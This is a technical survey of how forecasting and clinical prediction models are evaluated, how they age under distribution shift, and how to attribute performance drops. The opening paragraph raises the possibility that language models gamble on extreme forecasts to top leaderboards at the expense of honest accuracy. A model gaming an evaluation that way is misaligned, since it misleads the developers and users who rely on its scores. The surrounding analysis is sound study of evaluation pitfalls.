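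Ranking forecasters by score can reward gambling. In one example, a hidden coin sets the chance of "yes" for every question, at two-thirds if it lands heads and one-third if it lands tails. The honest forecast is 50%, which has an average logarithmic score of 0.693 either way (lower is better). A forecaster who bets on heads by always answering two-thirds scores about 0.637 if the coin lands heads and 0.868 if it lands tails. These average 0.752, which is worse than the honest score. But with enough questions, and some entrants betting each way, one of the gamblers will almost certainly come first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to putting the chance of winning ahead of the accuracy of each answer. It is unclear whether language models do anything like this, since their forecasts are often inconsistent with one another, but a developer who tests many models and keeps the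 best may accidentally select for it.

Asking more questions about the same period helps less than one would expect. If the score differences between two forecasters have a correlation $r$ between any two questions, then $n$ questions are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With $r=0.05$, a thousand questions are worth about 20.

The period available for testing is also getting shorter. A backtest of a new model has to use questions that resolved between its training cutoff and today, and developers now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster. This leaves fewer questions, all of them short-term, and success on these may not carry over to forecasts for years ahead. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that no single election or pandemic can decide the result. They add that they have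 not proved that published claims about language models' forecasting ability are too high, only that the tests behind those claims do not rule this out.

### What each remedy leaves open

| Remedy | What it controls | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Live questions | All leakage of outcomes, since none exist yet | Slow feedback; different questions in each period; copying of human forecasts; shared events |
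| Models trained only on text from before the forecast date | Memory of outcomes | Leaks through search and question choice; the skill of newer models |
| Frozen document stores | Pages written or edited later, if the dates are right | Memory of outcomes; question choice; gaps in the collection |
| Statistical adjustment | Memory of outcomes, on average | Leaks through search and question choice; small leaks; a poorly matched clean model |

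Ye and colleagues note that models with a dated cutoff and frozen document stores complement each other, because the cutoff keeps a model from remembering outcomes and the frozen store keeps it from finding them through search. However, few people want to know how well dated models forecast, and Zhang and Stadie consider a model whose training ended before every test question too outdated to stand in for the current one.

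The reliability of a frozen store depends on how its builders date each document. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses a web page's stated publication or modification date or, if there is none, the date when a crawler copied the page. Wang and colleagues always use the copying date, which is safer because nobody can edit a copy afterwards. Liptay and colleagues' store holds only old pages, but according to Wang and colleagues, a live Google search ranks them, so the ranking leak remains.

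Wang and colleagues' own test combines several of these controls. They posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The eight models they let search for evidence had all finished their initial training before that date. These models could search a frozen archive and the live web, where another language model screened each page by date without seeing the question. The screening model withheld 16% of the pages, and a stricter second check of 3,087 pages found 14 that it should have withheld. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from both sources together, so leaks through the live web can't explain most of the improvement. Every model did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive, which could mean a small leak or better coverage.

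With both sources, six of the eight models came close to the accuracy of the prediction market Polymarket on 54 questions that were also priced there. Wang and colleagues admit that some of the 287 questions were written with the outcomes visible. All 287 also share one forecast date, so the result covers only a single summer. Testing the same models over several periods would require earlier dates, which their training data already cover.

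## How deployed models age, and how predictions change outcomes

A backtest measures a model on a past period. People then use the model on data that keep changing. Write $P_t$ for the distribution at time $t$, and $f_{t_0}$ for a model that somebody fitted at time $t_0$ and then left alone. Its error at time $t$ is $R_{P_t}(f_{t_0})$. If that error rises, the model may be out of date, or the newer cases may simply be harder for any model. Refitting the same kind of model on recent data separates the two:

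$$\text{staleness}=R_{P_t}(f_{t_0})-R_{P_t}(f_t)$$

If a fraud model's error rate rises from 5% to 9%, but a newly trained model also gets 8% of the new cases wrong, only one percentage point of the increase is due to the old model's age. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) makes this comparison for a model trained once in January 2012, which falls further and further behind one updated every month.

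### Four patterns of change

In gradual drift, $P_t$ changes a little each month. *Calibration* (2019) gives the example of IVF in Europe, where over about ten years doctors moved towards transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more. Either change can make an older model mispredict the chance of a birth. Refitting the model regularly is usually enough to handle this kind of drift.

In a sudden break, the distribution changes on a particular date, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners. Including data from before the break can make a refitted model less accurate, but there is little data from after it.

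When change is recurring, as with the seasons, old conditions return, so discarding old data is a mistake. At the start of December, a model refitted every month on the latest three months would have been trained only on autumn data.

Finally, some inputs lie outside the range of all past data, such as a temperature higher than any on record. Whichever past data the model was trained on, its predictions for these inputs depend on how it extrapolates.

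### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate what share of American doctor visits were for flu-like illness. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), typically arrived two weeks late. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, many terms will match flu data just because people search for them in winter, and the engineers had to remove some about high-school basketball. The model then completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season.

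Google updated the model that year, but the new version had a different problem. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–2012 season and more than double the CDC's figures in early 2013.

On its own, the service's model was less accurate than a simple baseline projected from the CDC's older figures and the usual seasonal pattern, with a mean absolute error of 0.486 compared with 0.311. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information. One week's error also helped to predict the next week's, so regular recalibration could have removed much of the excess error.

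Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause of the overestimates than alarming news stories, which were often blamed for prompting healthy people to search about flu. News stories could account for one bad winter but hardly for two years of overestimates, and the model had worked during earlier flu scares. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu, which would be concept shift. Searches about flu treatments, and about telling flu from a cold, did closely follow the model's errors. But Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders could not confirm that the search engine changes caused the errors.

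### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An external validation in Ann Arbor, Michigan, covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own fact sheet, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model raised alerts for 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, so only about 12% of the alerts were correct. Only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

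This failure doesn't show that the model aged, because nobody had shown that it once worked better at that hospital. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that points to a problem with timing. Among 77,000 hospitalised adults, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

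In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can fit to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found that the second was better in all four. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version in a fifth system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring it.

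| Evaluation | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ann Arbor, 2018–2019 | First | 0.63 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | First | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Second | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues, three definitions of sepsis | Second | 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, highest score per stay | Second | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, every score separately | Second | 0.62 |

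The last two rows come from the same 31,951 hospital stays. Scoring each stay by its highest prediction before sepsis began shows whether the model ever ranked the right patients highly. Scoring every prediction is closer to what a nurse sees at a given moment. Alerts were correct 14.5% of the time by the first method and 4% by the second.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also differed between the health systems studied by Wong and colleagues. It was 14 out of 100 in one and 37 in another. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The AUC was lowest in the two systems with the most sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports the same pattern for the first version of the model at nine hospitals. The reason may be that sepsis is harder to recognise among patients who are already very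 ill.

The second version is an improvement, but many hospitals have not adopted it. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

### Studies that follow models over time

The best-known figure on ageing comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets and simulated deployments on random dates. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data and tested it some time $\Delta$ later, recording

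$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta)=\frac{\text{squared error at }t_0+\Delta}{\text{squared error at }t_0}$$

Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 pairs. Some errors grew slowly, while others stayed low for a year and then rose steeply. In some cases the typical error barely changed but the worst errors grew. A few models of patient traffic and weather kept about the same accuracy for several years.

The 91% figure does not measure how large the deterioration was, and 26 of the 32 datasets were about flight delays or share prices. *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly warns against reading the figure as the proportion of medical tools that will degrade.

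The expected error of a fixed model depends only on the model and on $P_t$, so it cannot change unless $P_t$ does. Vela and colleagues nevertheless describe ageing as separate from drift in the data, because they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes and found that one model could fail where another stayed accurate. Their results show that a shift too subtle to notice in a plot of the outcome can make one model fail while another stays accurate.

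Newer studies have found anything from rapid decay to almost none. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a model that predicts which online forum questions will attract the most engagement. Its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks, so by the end it ranked questions slightly worse than chance.

Some models age slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used 2018 data to test models that predict patient deaths in Hong Kong. A model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on patients from 2017 and 0.881, the best result, for one trained on patients from 2013. Using ten-year-old training data therefore lowered the AUC by less than 0.03, though these figures don't measure calibration.

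In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared types of neural network on several tasks. Models that sorted scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025 by subject lost only about 3 points of AUC on later years. On American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, where the task was to tell male from female students, the most accurate networks fell from about 93% to 79%, and the simplest fell from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the best model at training time is often the least robust. Yet the networks that lost the most accuracy were still, on average, 17 points more accurate than the simplest one on future years, although this advantage disappeared for the most distant years. A user who chose the network that decayed most slowly would therefore have chosen the one with the lowest average accuracy.

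Two medical studies show that the choice of metric affects when ageing becomes visible. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months without any change to the models. One measure was the calibration slope $\beta$, from fitting

$$\log\frac{P(Y{=}1)}{P(Y{=}0)}=\alpha+\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to the stated probabilities $p$. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the probabilities are too extreme. In a system that predicted transfers to intensive care, the AUC slipped from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months and to 0.78 afterwards, while the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. With $\alpha=0$, a slope of 0.71 means that a stated risk of 90% is really 83%, and one of 10% is really 17%. A system that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics nearly kept its AUC (0.84 to 0.82), though its slope fell to 0.85. Missing inputs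 went with worse calibration in all four systems, but this is an association in a single healthcare organisation.

The other study concerns a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to flag the 10% of patients most likely to die or go into hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found no significant change between the scores of December 2016 and those of December 2018. By the scores of December 2020, precision, the share of flagged patients who had the outcome, had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%. But the outcome had also become rarer, at 3.0% instead of 3.8%. Since the model always flags a tenth of patients,

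$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{0.10}$$

In both years, the model identified about 48% of the patients who went on to have the outcome (its sensitivity), so nearly all of the drop in precision came from the lower prevalence.

Kolla and colleagues link the change mainly to the Covid-19 pandemic, but most of the fall in precision came before the pandemic could have had much effect. Precision was already down to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores, whose 90-day outcome window ended in March 2020.

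### Weather beyond the record

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, while physics-based models calculate how the atmosphere will move and heat up. Leading AI models have beaten the best physics-based forecasts on many standard scores, but *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) compared the two types only on record heat, cold and wind. There, the European weather centre's main physics-based model had smaller errors than three prominent AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

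Such failures barely change average scores. Suppose an AI model's error is 10% lower than a physics-based model's on ordinary days and 50% higher on record days, and one day in a thousand is a record day. The AI model's average error is still 9.9% lower.

Testing only on record days rewards any forecaster who predicts extremes too often. That doesn't seem to explain this result, since the AI models also predicted too few records overall. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may do better.

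*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) tested extrapolation by comparing versions of one AI model trained with and without the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). Both were about equally accurate for global weather, but the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast category 5 storms. Another version, trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, had some success forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A model can therefore sometimes forecast an event that is new to a region if its training data include similar events from other regions.

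### When the prediction changes the outcome

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a sepsis alert is supposed to change what happens to the patient. Perdomo and colleagues gave the general problem a name and a theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's error in use, which they call its performative risk, is

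$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. A performatively optimal model minimises $\text{PR}(\theta)$. A performatively stable model $\theta_S$ is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_S\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(\theta_S)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big]$$

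Retraining a stable model on data collected after its deployment leaves it unchanged, but a different model might still perform better, even after its own deployment had changed the data.

Suppose investors read a published probability $p$ that a start-up will survive, and their reaction makes the true probability $0.2+0.6p$. A forecast of 50% is stable, since half of such start-ups then survive, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecast of 0% leads to a survival rate of 20%, and a forecast of 100% leads to a rate of 80%. Both of these forecasts are miscalibrated, but they have the lowest possible expected score, 0.20, because they make the outcome easier to predict.

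Regular retraining leads to the stable forecast. A forecaster who first predicts that 90% of start-ups will survive sees 74% survive, publishes 74%, sees 64% survive, and gradually approaches 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the model changes the data little enough. Stable and optimal models are not necessarily good for the start-ups, because both are defined only by prediction error.

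### An alert that seems to fail because it helped

Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 deteriorations. The records now show 100 alerts and 20 deteriorations, so measured precision is 20%, although the model was right about 60 patients. If $\pi$ is the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate untreated and $e$ is the share of those whom treatment saves, then

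$$\text{measured precision}=\pi(1-e)$$

An alert with $\pi=0.2$ and $e=0$, which identifies few of the right patients and helps none, would also measure 20%.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments confounding medical interventions. Retraining on the affected records makes the problem worse because the new model learns to predict a 20% risk for patients like these. It may then stop flagging them, and doctors may stop preventing their deterioration. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites an earlier warning that models that alter their own data can become hazardous if nobody monitors them.

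This may also affect the evidence on ageing. In Kopanitsa's study, all four systems came to predict more events than occurred, as would happen if treatment prevented some of the predicted events. The excess was largest in the two acute-care systems, which gave staff a list of high-risk patients or a real-time alert. Kopanitsa attributes the change mainly to missing and late data, but the study cannot show how much of it came from patients whom the systems helped.

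Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the label that makes it count as correct. They found that the rate of sepsis was about the same as before the new version, and that the previous version had already been raising alerts. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rate could also have stayed steady because extra labels offset prevented cases.

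### A prophecy that stays accurate while patients die

A model can cause harm and still look accurate. In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Forty of the first group and 80 of the second survive, and a model correctly learns to predict survival rates of 40% and 80%. The hospital then spares patients the harsh treatment if their predicted survival is below 50%. Without it, only 10 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive.

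| | Everyone treated | Treatment only if predicted survival is at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Thirty more patients die, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such models harmful self-fulfilling prophecies in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A calibration check would at first detect the problem, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 10% now survive. But if the developers retrain the model, it will predict 10%, the hospital will continue to withhold treatment, and the model will be calibrated and performatively stable. Its expected Brier score will be 0.125, better than the original 0.20.

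van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the distribution of outcomes, and they call it useless for decisions. The reasoning is short. If 40% of the patients with a predicted survival of 40% survived before, and 40% still do, then using the model has made no difference to that group's survival rate. "Useless" goes a little too far, however. A hospital that withholds a harsh treatment without lowering survival has still spared its patients the side effects.

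### Study designs that can measure success

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions on current patients but nobody sees them. Dutta and colleagues ran one for nearly six months at nine hospitals and detected no drift. This design measures the 60% in the alert example correctly, because the predictions cannot affect anyone's treatment. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. No patient benefits from the model during the trial, and the results don't show whether doctors would use the alerts well. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently but could not, because the hospitals relied on them for care.

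A randomised trial can measure the benefit of the alerts. If a computer shows the alert for a random half of 200 flagged patients, about 20 of the 100 with visible alerts will deteriorate, compared with 60 of the other 100. The rate in the second group is the model's true precision, and the difference between the groups is the effect of showing the alert. Hiding the alerts leads to 40 deteriorations that they would have prevented, although nobody could have been sure of that beforehand. Doctors may apply what they learn from visible alerts to patients in the other group, which would make the effect look smaller. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but usually requires more patients.

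The same design would show that the cancer model is harmful if the trial compared survival instead of accuracy. Overall survival is 60% under the old practice and 45% under the new rule. A trial with about 170 patients in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Hospitals that cannot randomise can try to estimate from ordinary records what would have happened without treatment. For flagged patients with recorded characteristics $x$, the estimate is

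$$\pi=\sum_x P(Y{=}1\mid \text{flagged, untreated},x)\,P(x\mid\text{flagged})$$

This method doesn't require withholding alerts from any patient, but it assumes that $x$ includes everything that affected both the doctor's decision and the outcome. If doctors treat the patients who look worst, and the records don't capture how they look, the untreated patients will be healthier than the treated ones and the estimate of $\pi$ will be too low. The method also needs some untreated patients of every kind, which it won't have if doctors respond to every alert.

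Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model is even easier, but it mixes the model's effect with the effects of everything else that changed over that period. In the veterans' data, the rate of deaths and hospital stays fell by about a fifth between early 2019 and early 2020. A hospital that had introduced a useless alert between those dates could easily have credited the alert with the improvement.

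## Finding the causes of a drop in performance

When a model's error rises, the people responsible for it may need to collect more data, record another variable, repair a measurement or stop using the model. The right choice depends on what changed in the data, how much each change contributed to the rise and which cases were most affected. Refitting the model on recent data doesn't show any of these, though it does show how much of the error comes from using an outdated model.

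### Dividing one rise between two changes

In the example with two groups, the share of easy cases fell from 80% to 50% and the error on easy cases rose from 5% to 15%, so total error rose from 10% to 22.5%. Suppose the mix changes first. Total error goes to 17.5%, a rise of 7.5 points, and the higher error on easy cases then adds 5. If the error on easy cases rises first, total error goes to

$$0.8\times 15\%+0.2\times 30\%=18\%$$

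which is a rise of 8 points, and the new mix then adds 4.5.

| | Points due to the mix | Points due to the changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Mix changes first | 7.5 | 5 |
| Relation changes first | 4.5 | 8 |
| Average of the two orders | 6 | 6.5 |

So which change seems to have done more damage depends on the order. On their own, the two changes would add 7.5 and 8 points, a total of 15.5, or 3 more than the actual rise of 12.5. The totals differ because the new mix replaces 30% of the cases, all easy, with hard ones, which the 10-point rise doesn't affect. The data don't determine how to divide those 3 points between the two changes.

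Some analysts fix the order in advance. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a procedure for credit scores that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The procedure first tests whether a change in the composition of the borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does. It attributes the rest to a decline in the model itself, consistent with concept shift. In the two-group example, an analyst who starts with the mix would assign 5 points to the changed relation. With real data, the remainder also includes any errors from the earlier steps.

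The average over all orders is called the Shapley value, and game theorists use it to divide joint earnings among partners. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply it to models. Let $v(C)$ be the rise in error when only the changes in the set $C$ happen. With $k$ possible changes, the share of change $d$ is

$$A_d=\frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(B_d\cup\{d\})-v(B_d)\big]$$

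where $B_d$ is the set of changes that come before $d$ in a given order. These shares add up to the total rise, and anything that didn't change gets zero. Swapping source and target reverses every sign, which isn't true of a fixed order. If the mix always goes first, it accounts for +7.5 points on the way from source to target but only −4.5 on the way back.

The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a drop in performance among its causes, but it doesn't estimate how much a repair would gain. Restoring the old error on easy cases under the new mix would lower total error by 5 points, not the 6.5 that the Shapley value assigns to that cause. Restoring only the old mix would lower it by 4.5.

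Zhang and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, leaving out some older patients to create one large, known change, and applied it in the South. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of the rise, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data removed 36.6% of the gap. This worked better than retraining on the Southern data, which they had limited to 250 cases.

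### Choosing what counts as a change

Before dividing a drop in performance among its causes, an analyst has to decide which parts of the distribution can change separately. Zhang and colleagues take these parts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and assume that the graph is correct and includes every relevant variable. They point out that an analyst generally cannot tell from data alone which of two variables causes the other.

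The choice can matter more than the order. Take the invented rates from the pneumonia example, where 80% of sick patients and 10% of other patients cough, and a model that diagnoses the disease whenever a patient coughs. If the share of patients with the disease rises from 20% to 50%, the model's error rate rises from 12% to 15%. Splitting the distribution into $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$ assigns all 3 points to the higher prevalence. Splitting it into $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ gives very different answers:

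| | Points due to how many patients cough | Points due to what a cough means |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of symptoms changes first | +5.9 | −2.9 |
| Relation changes first | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| Shapley value | +2.2 | +0.8 |

All of these sums are correct, but only the split by $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$ matches the actual change, in which a disease became more common. Someone who used the other split might look for a change in the disease itself.

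### The DISDE method

Both orders require the model's error in hypothetical populations, which sometimes can't be estimated from any data. For example, if the target includes patients over 80 and the source had none, nobody can estimate how often the model would have been wrong about them under the source's relation between inputs and outcome. Cai and colleagues designed DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition") to avoid this problem by comparing the source and target relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both populations.

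To do this it uses a shared distribution $S$. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of the inputs in the source and the target, the density of $S$ is

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

which is close to zero wherever $p$ or $q$ is. Let $r_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on source cases with inputs $x$, and $r_Q(x)$ its average loss on target cases with the same inputs. The rise in error then splits into three terms:

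$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{source mix to shared mix}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{shared mix to target mix}}$$

If the group is the only input in the two-group example, the shared density before rescaling is $0.8\times 0.5/1.3\approx 0.31$ for easy cases and $0.2\times 0.5/0.7\approx 0.14$ for hard ones, so 68% of the shared distribution is easy. At that mix, total error is 12.9% with the source's error rates and 19.8% with the target's. Error therefore rises from 10% to 12.9%, then to 19.8%, and finally to 22.5%, which makes the three terms about 2.9, 6.8 and 2.7 points.

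With many inputs, estimating $p$ and $q$ directly is hopeless. DISDE instead pools the inputs from both populations and trains a classifier to guess where each case came from. Let $\pi(x)$ be the classifier's probability that a case came from the target, and $\alpha$ the share of pooled cases that did. Source and target cases get the weights

$$w_P=\frac{\pi(x)}{(1-\alpha)\pi(x)+\alpha(1-\pi(x))},\qquad w_Q=\frac{1-\pi(x)}{(1-\alpha)\pi(x)+\alpha(1-\pi(x))}$$

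The weighted average loss over source cases estimates $\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]$, and the weighted average over target cases estimates $\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]$. In the example, with samples of equal size from both populations, a good classifier gives an easy case a 38% probability of coming from the target and a hard case 71%. Weighting the source cases by these probabilities lowers their share of easy cases from 80% to the required 68%.

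$S$ can be defined in other ways. Taking the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ gives terms of 2.1, 7.1 and 3.2 points in the example. An equal blend of the two mixes gives 3.75, 6.5 and 2.25, which assigns 6.5 points to the relation and 6 to the mix, the same split as the Shapley value gives. Cai and colleagues report that the choice of $S$ made little difference to their qualitative conclusions.

They suggest a remedy for each term. When the step from source mix to shared mix is large, the target has more of the cases on which the model already did poorly, and retraining with more weight on those cases may be enough. A large step from shared mix to target mix indicates cases that were rare or absent in the source, so developers need to collect more of them. If the relation has changed, they can look for a missing variable or gather enough labelled target data to train a new model.

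Reweighting the source cases cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the DISDE formula to surveys that companies have language models answer in place of consumers. If a simulated panel has too many young city dwellers, the company can give them less weight. But if the simulated young city dwellers are also keener to buy than real ones, the forecast will still be too high after reweighting, and the company has to correct the answers or discard them.

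### Tests on census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose causes they mostly knew. The table gives each term in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Shift | Source mix to shared mix | Changed relation | Shared mix to target mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.7) |
| Employment, trained only on people up to 25 | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 17.2 (0.3) |
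| Employment, trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.6) |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.4) | 4.6 (0.2) |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 (0.1) | 5.3 (0.4) | 1.5 (0.1) |

For the model whose accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, DISDE attributed about three-quarters of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland are better educated on average, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. When education was included, a new model trained in West Virginia reached 70% accuracy in Maryland. This confirms that DISDE can detect the effect of a missing variable. But it didn't show which variable was missing, so an analyst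 who hadn't removed education would have had to guess.

In the two age experiments, the target was the general population. A model trained only on people up to 25 was 66% accurate on it, and DISDE attributed almost the whole drop to people unlike those in the training data. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. DISDE's terms imply that the original model was about 83% accurate on young people, so adding older people to the training data recovered less than half of the loss. Most of the remaining loss may occur because older people's employment is harder to predict from these inputs.

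When the training data included people of all ages but too many young ones, accuracy on the general population was 69%, and giving the older people more weight raised it to 80%. Cai and colleagues argue that the larger step from source mix to shared mix (2.0 points instead of 0.2) indicated that reweighting would help. Yet the step from shared mix to target mix was still the largest term, which by their own guide means new data is needed. They concede elsewhere that the division between the two mix terms can be arbitrary. Before collecting new data, it is safer to check how many source cases resemble the target cases on which the model does badly.

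The satellite experiment shows why a method made for distribution shift didn't help. The task was to classify land use, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks) trains a network to produce internal features that are useful for the task but don't reveal whether an image came from the source or the target. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to these features instead of the raw inputs. DANN nearly removed the part of the drop caused by the changed mix of features, but the relation between features and labels differed between source and target, unlike under ordinary training. The total drop was about 7 points with both DANN and ordinary training.

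Making a network's features match across source and target data forces errors when the true class proportions differ. Suppose, for example, that 80% of source images and 50% of target images show buildings, and the network classifies every source image correctly. If its features have exactly the same distribution in both sets, it will label 80% of the target images as buildings too, and at least 30% of the target images will be misclassified.

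This experiment also shows that concept shift depends on how a model represents its inputs. On the same images and labels, DISDE detected no change in the relation between features and labels for one network and a large change for the other.

### Finding the cases that suffer

Average performance can hide a group for which the model has become much worse. In a case study of California and Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues traced much of a drop in accuracy to English proficiency. They found the affected people with an extension of DISDE. They fitted one model to each population, both weighted towards the shared distribution, and then trained a small decision tree to find where the two models' predictions differed most. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Rican cases from the group the tree identified to the Californian training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random ones. This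 held for five types of model, though Liu and colleagues call the study an illustration and not a rigorous analysis.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, turn the search into a statistical test called SHIFT. OODSelect looks for cases on which better models do worse, whereas SHIFT looks for cases on which a single model has become worse. The user first chooses the smallest group worth worrying about and the largest acceptable rise in error, $\tau$. For the changed relation, the hypothesis under test is that every sufficiently large group $A$ satisfies

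$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q(X)-r_P(X)\mid X\in A]\le\tau$$

SHIFT uses part of the data to find a group that seems to violate this condition and the rest to test that group. This split keeps chance patterns found in the search from counting as evidence in the test. In the two-group example, the changed relation adds 5 points on average at the target's mix, which is within a tolerance of 5, but it adds 10 points among easy cases, which exceeds the tolerance. A similar test covers changes in the mix.

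If either test finds a harmed group, SHIFT then tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the harm. It lists every explanation it cannot reject. When data are scarce, failing to reject an explanation is only weak evidence for it, and small datasets will leave many explanations on the list. SHIFT can also miss harmed groups. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected a planted change in the relation in 56% of runs and a planted change in the mix in 94%.

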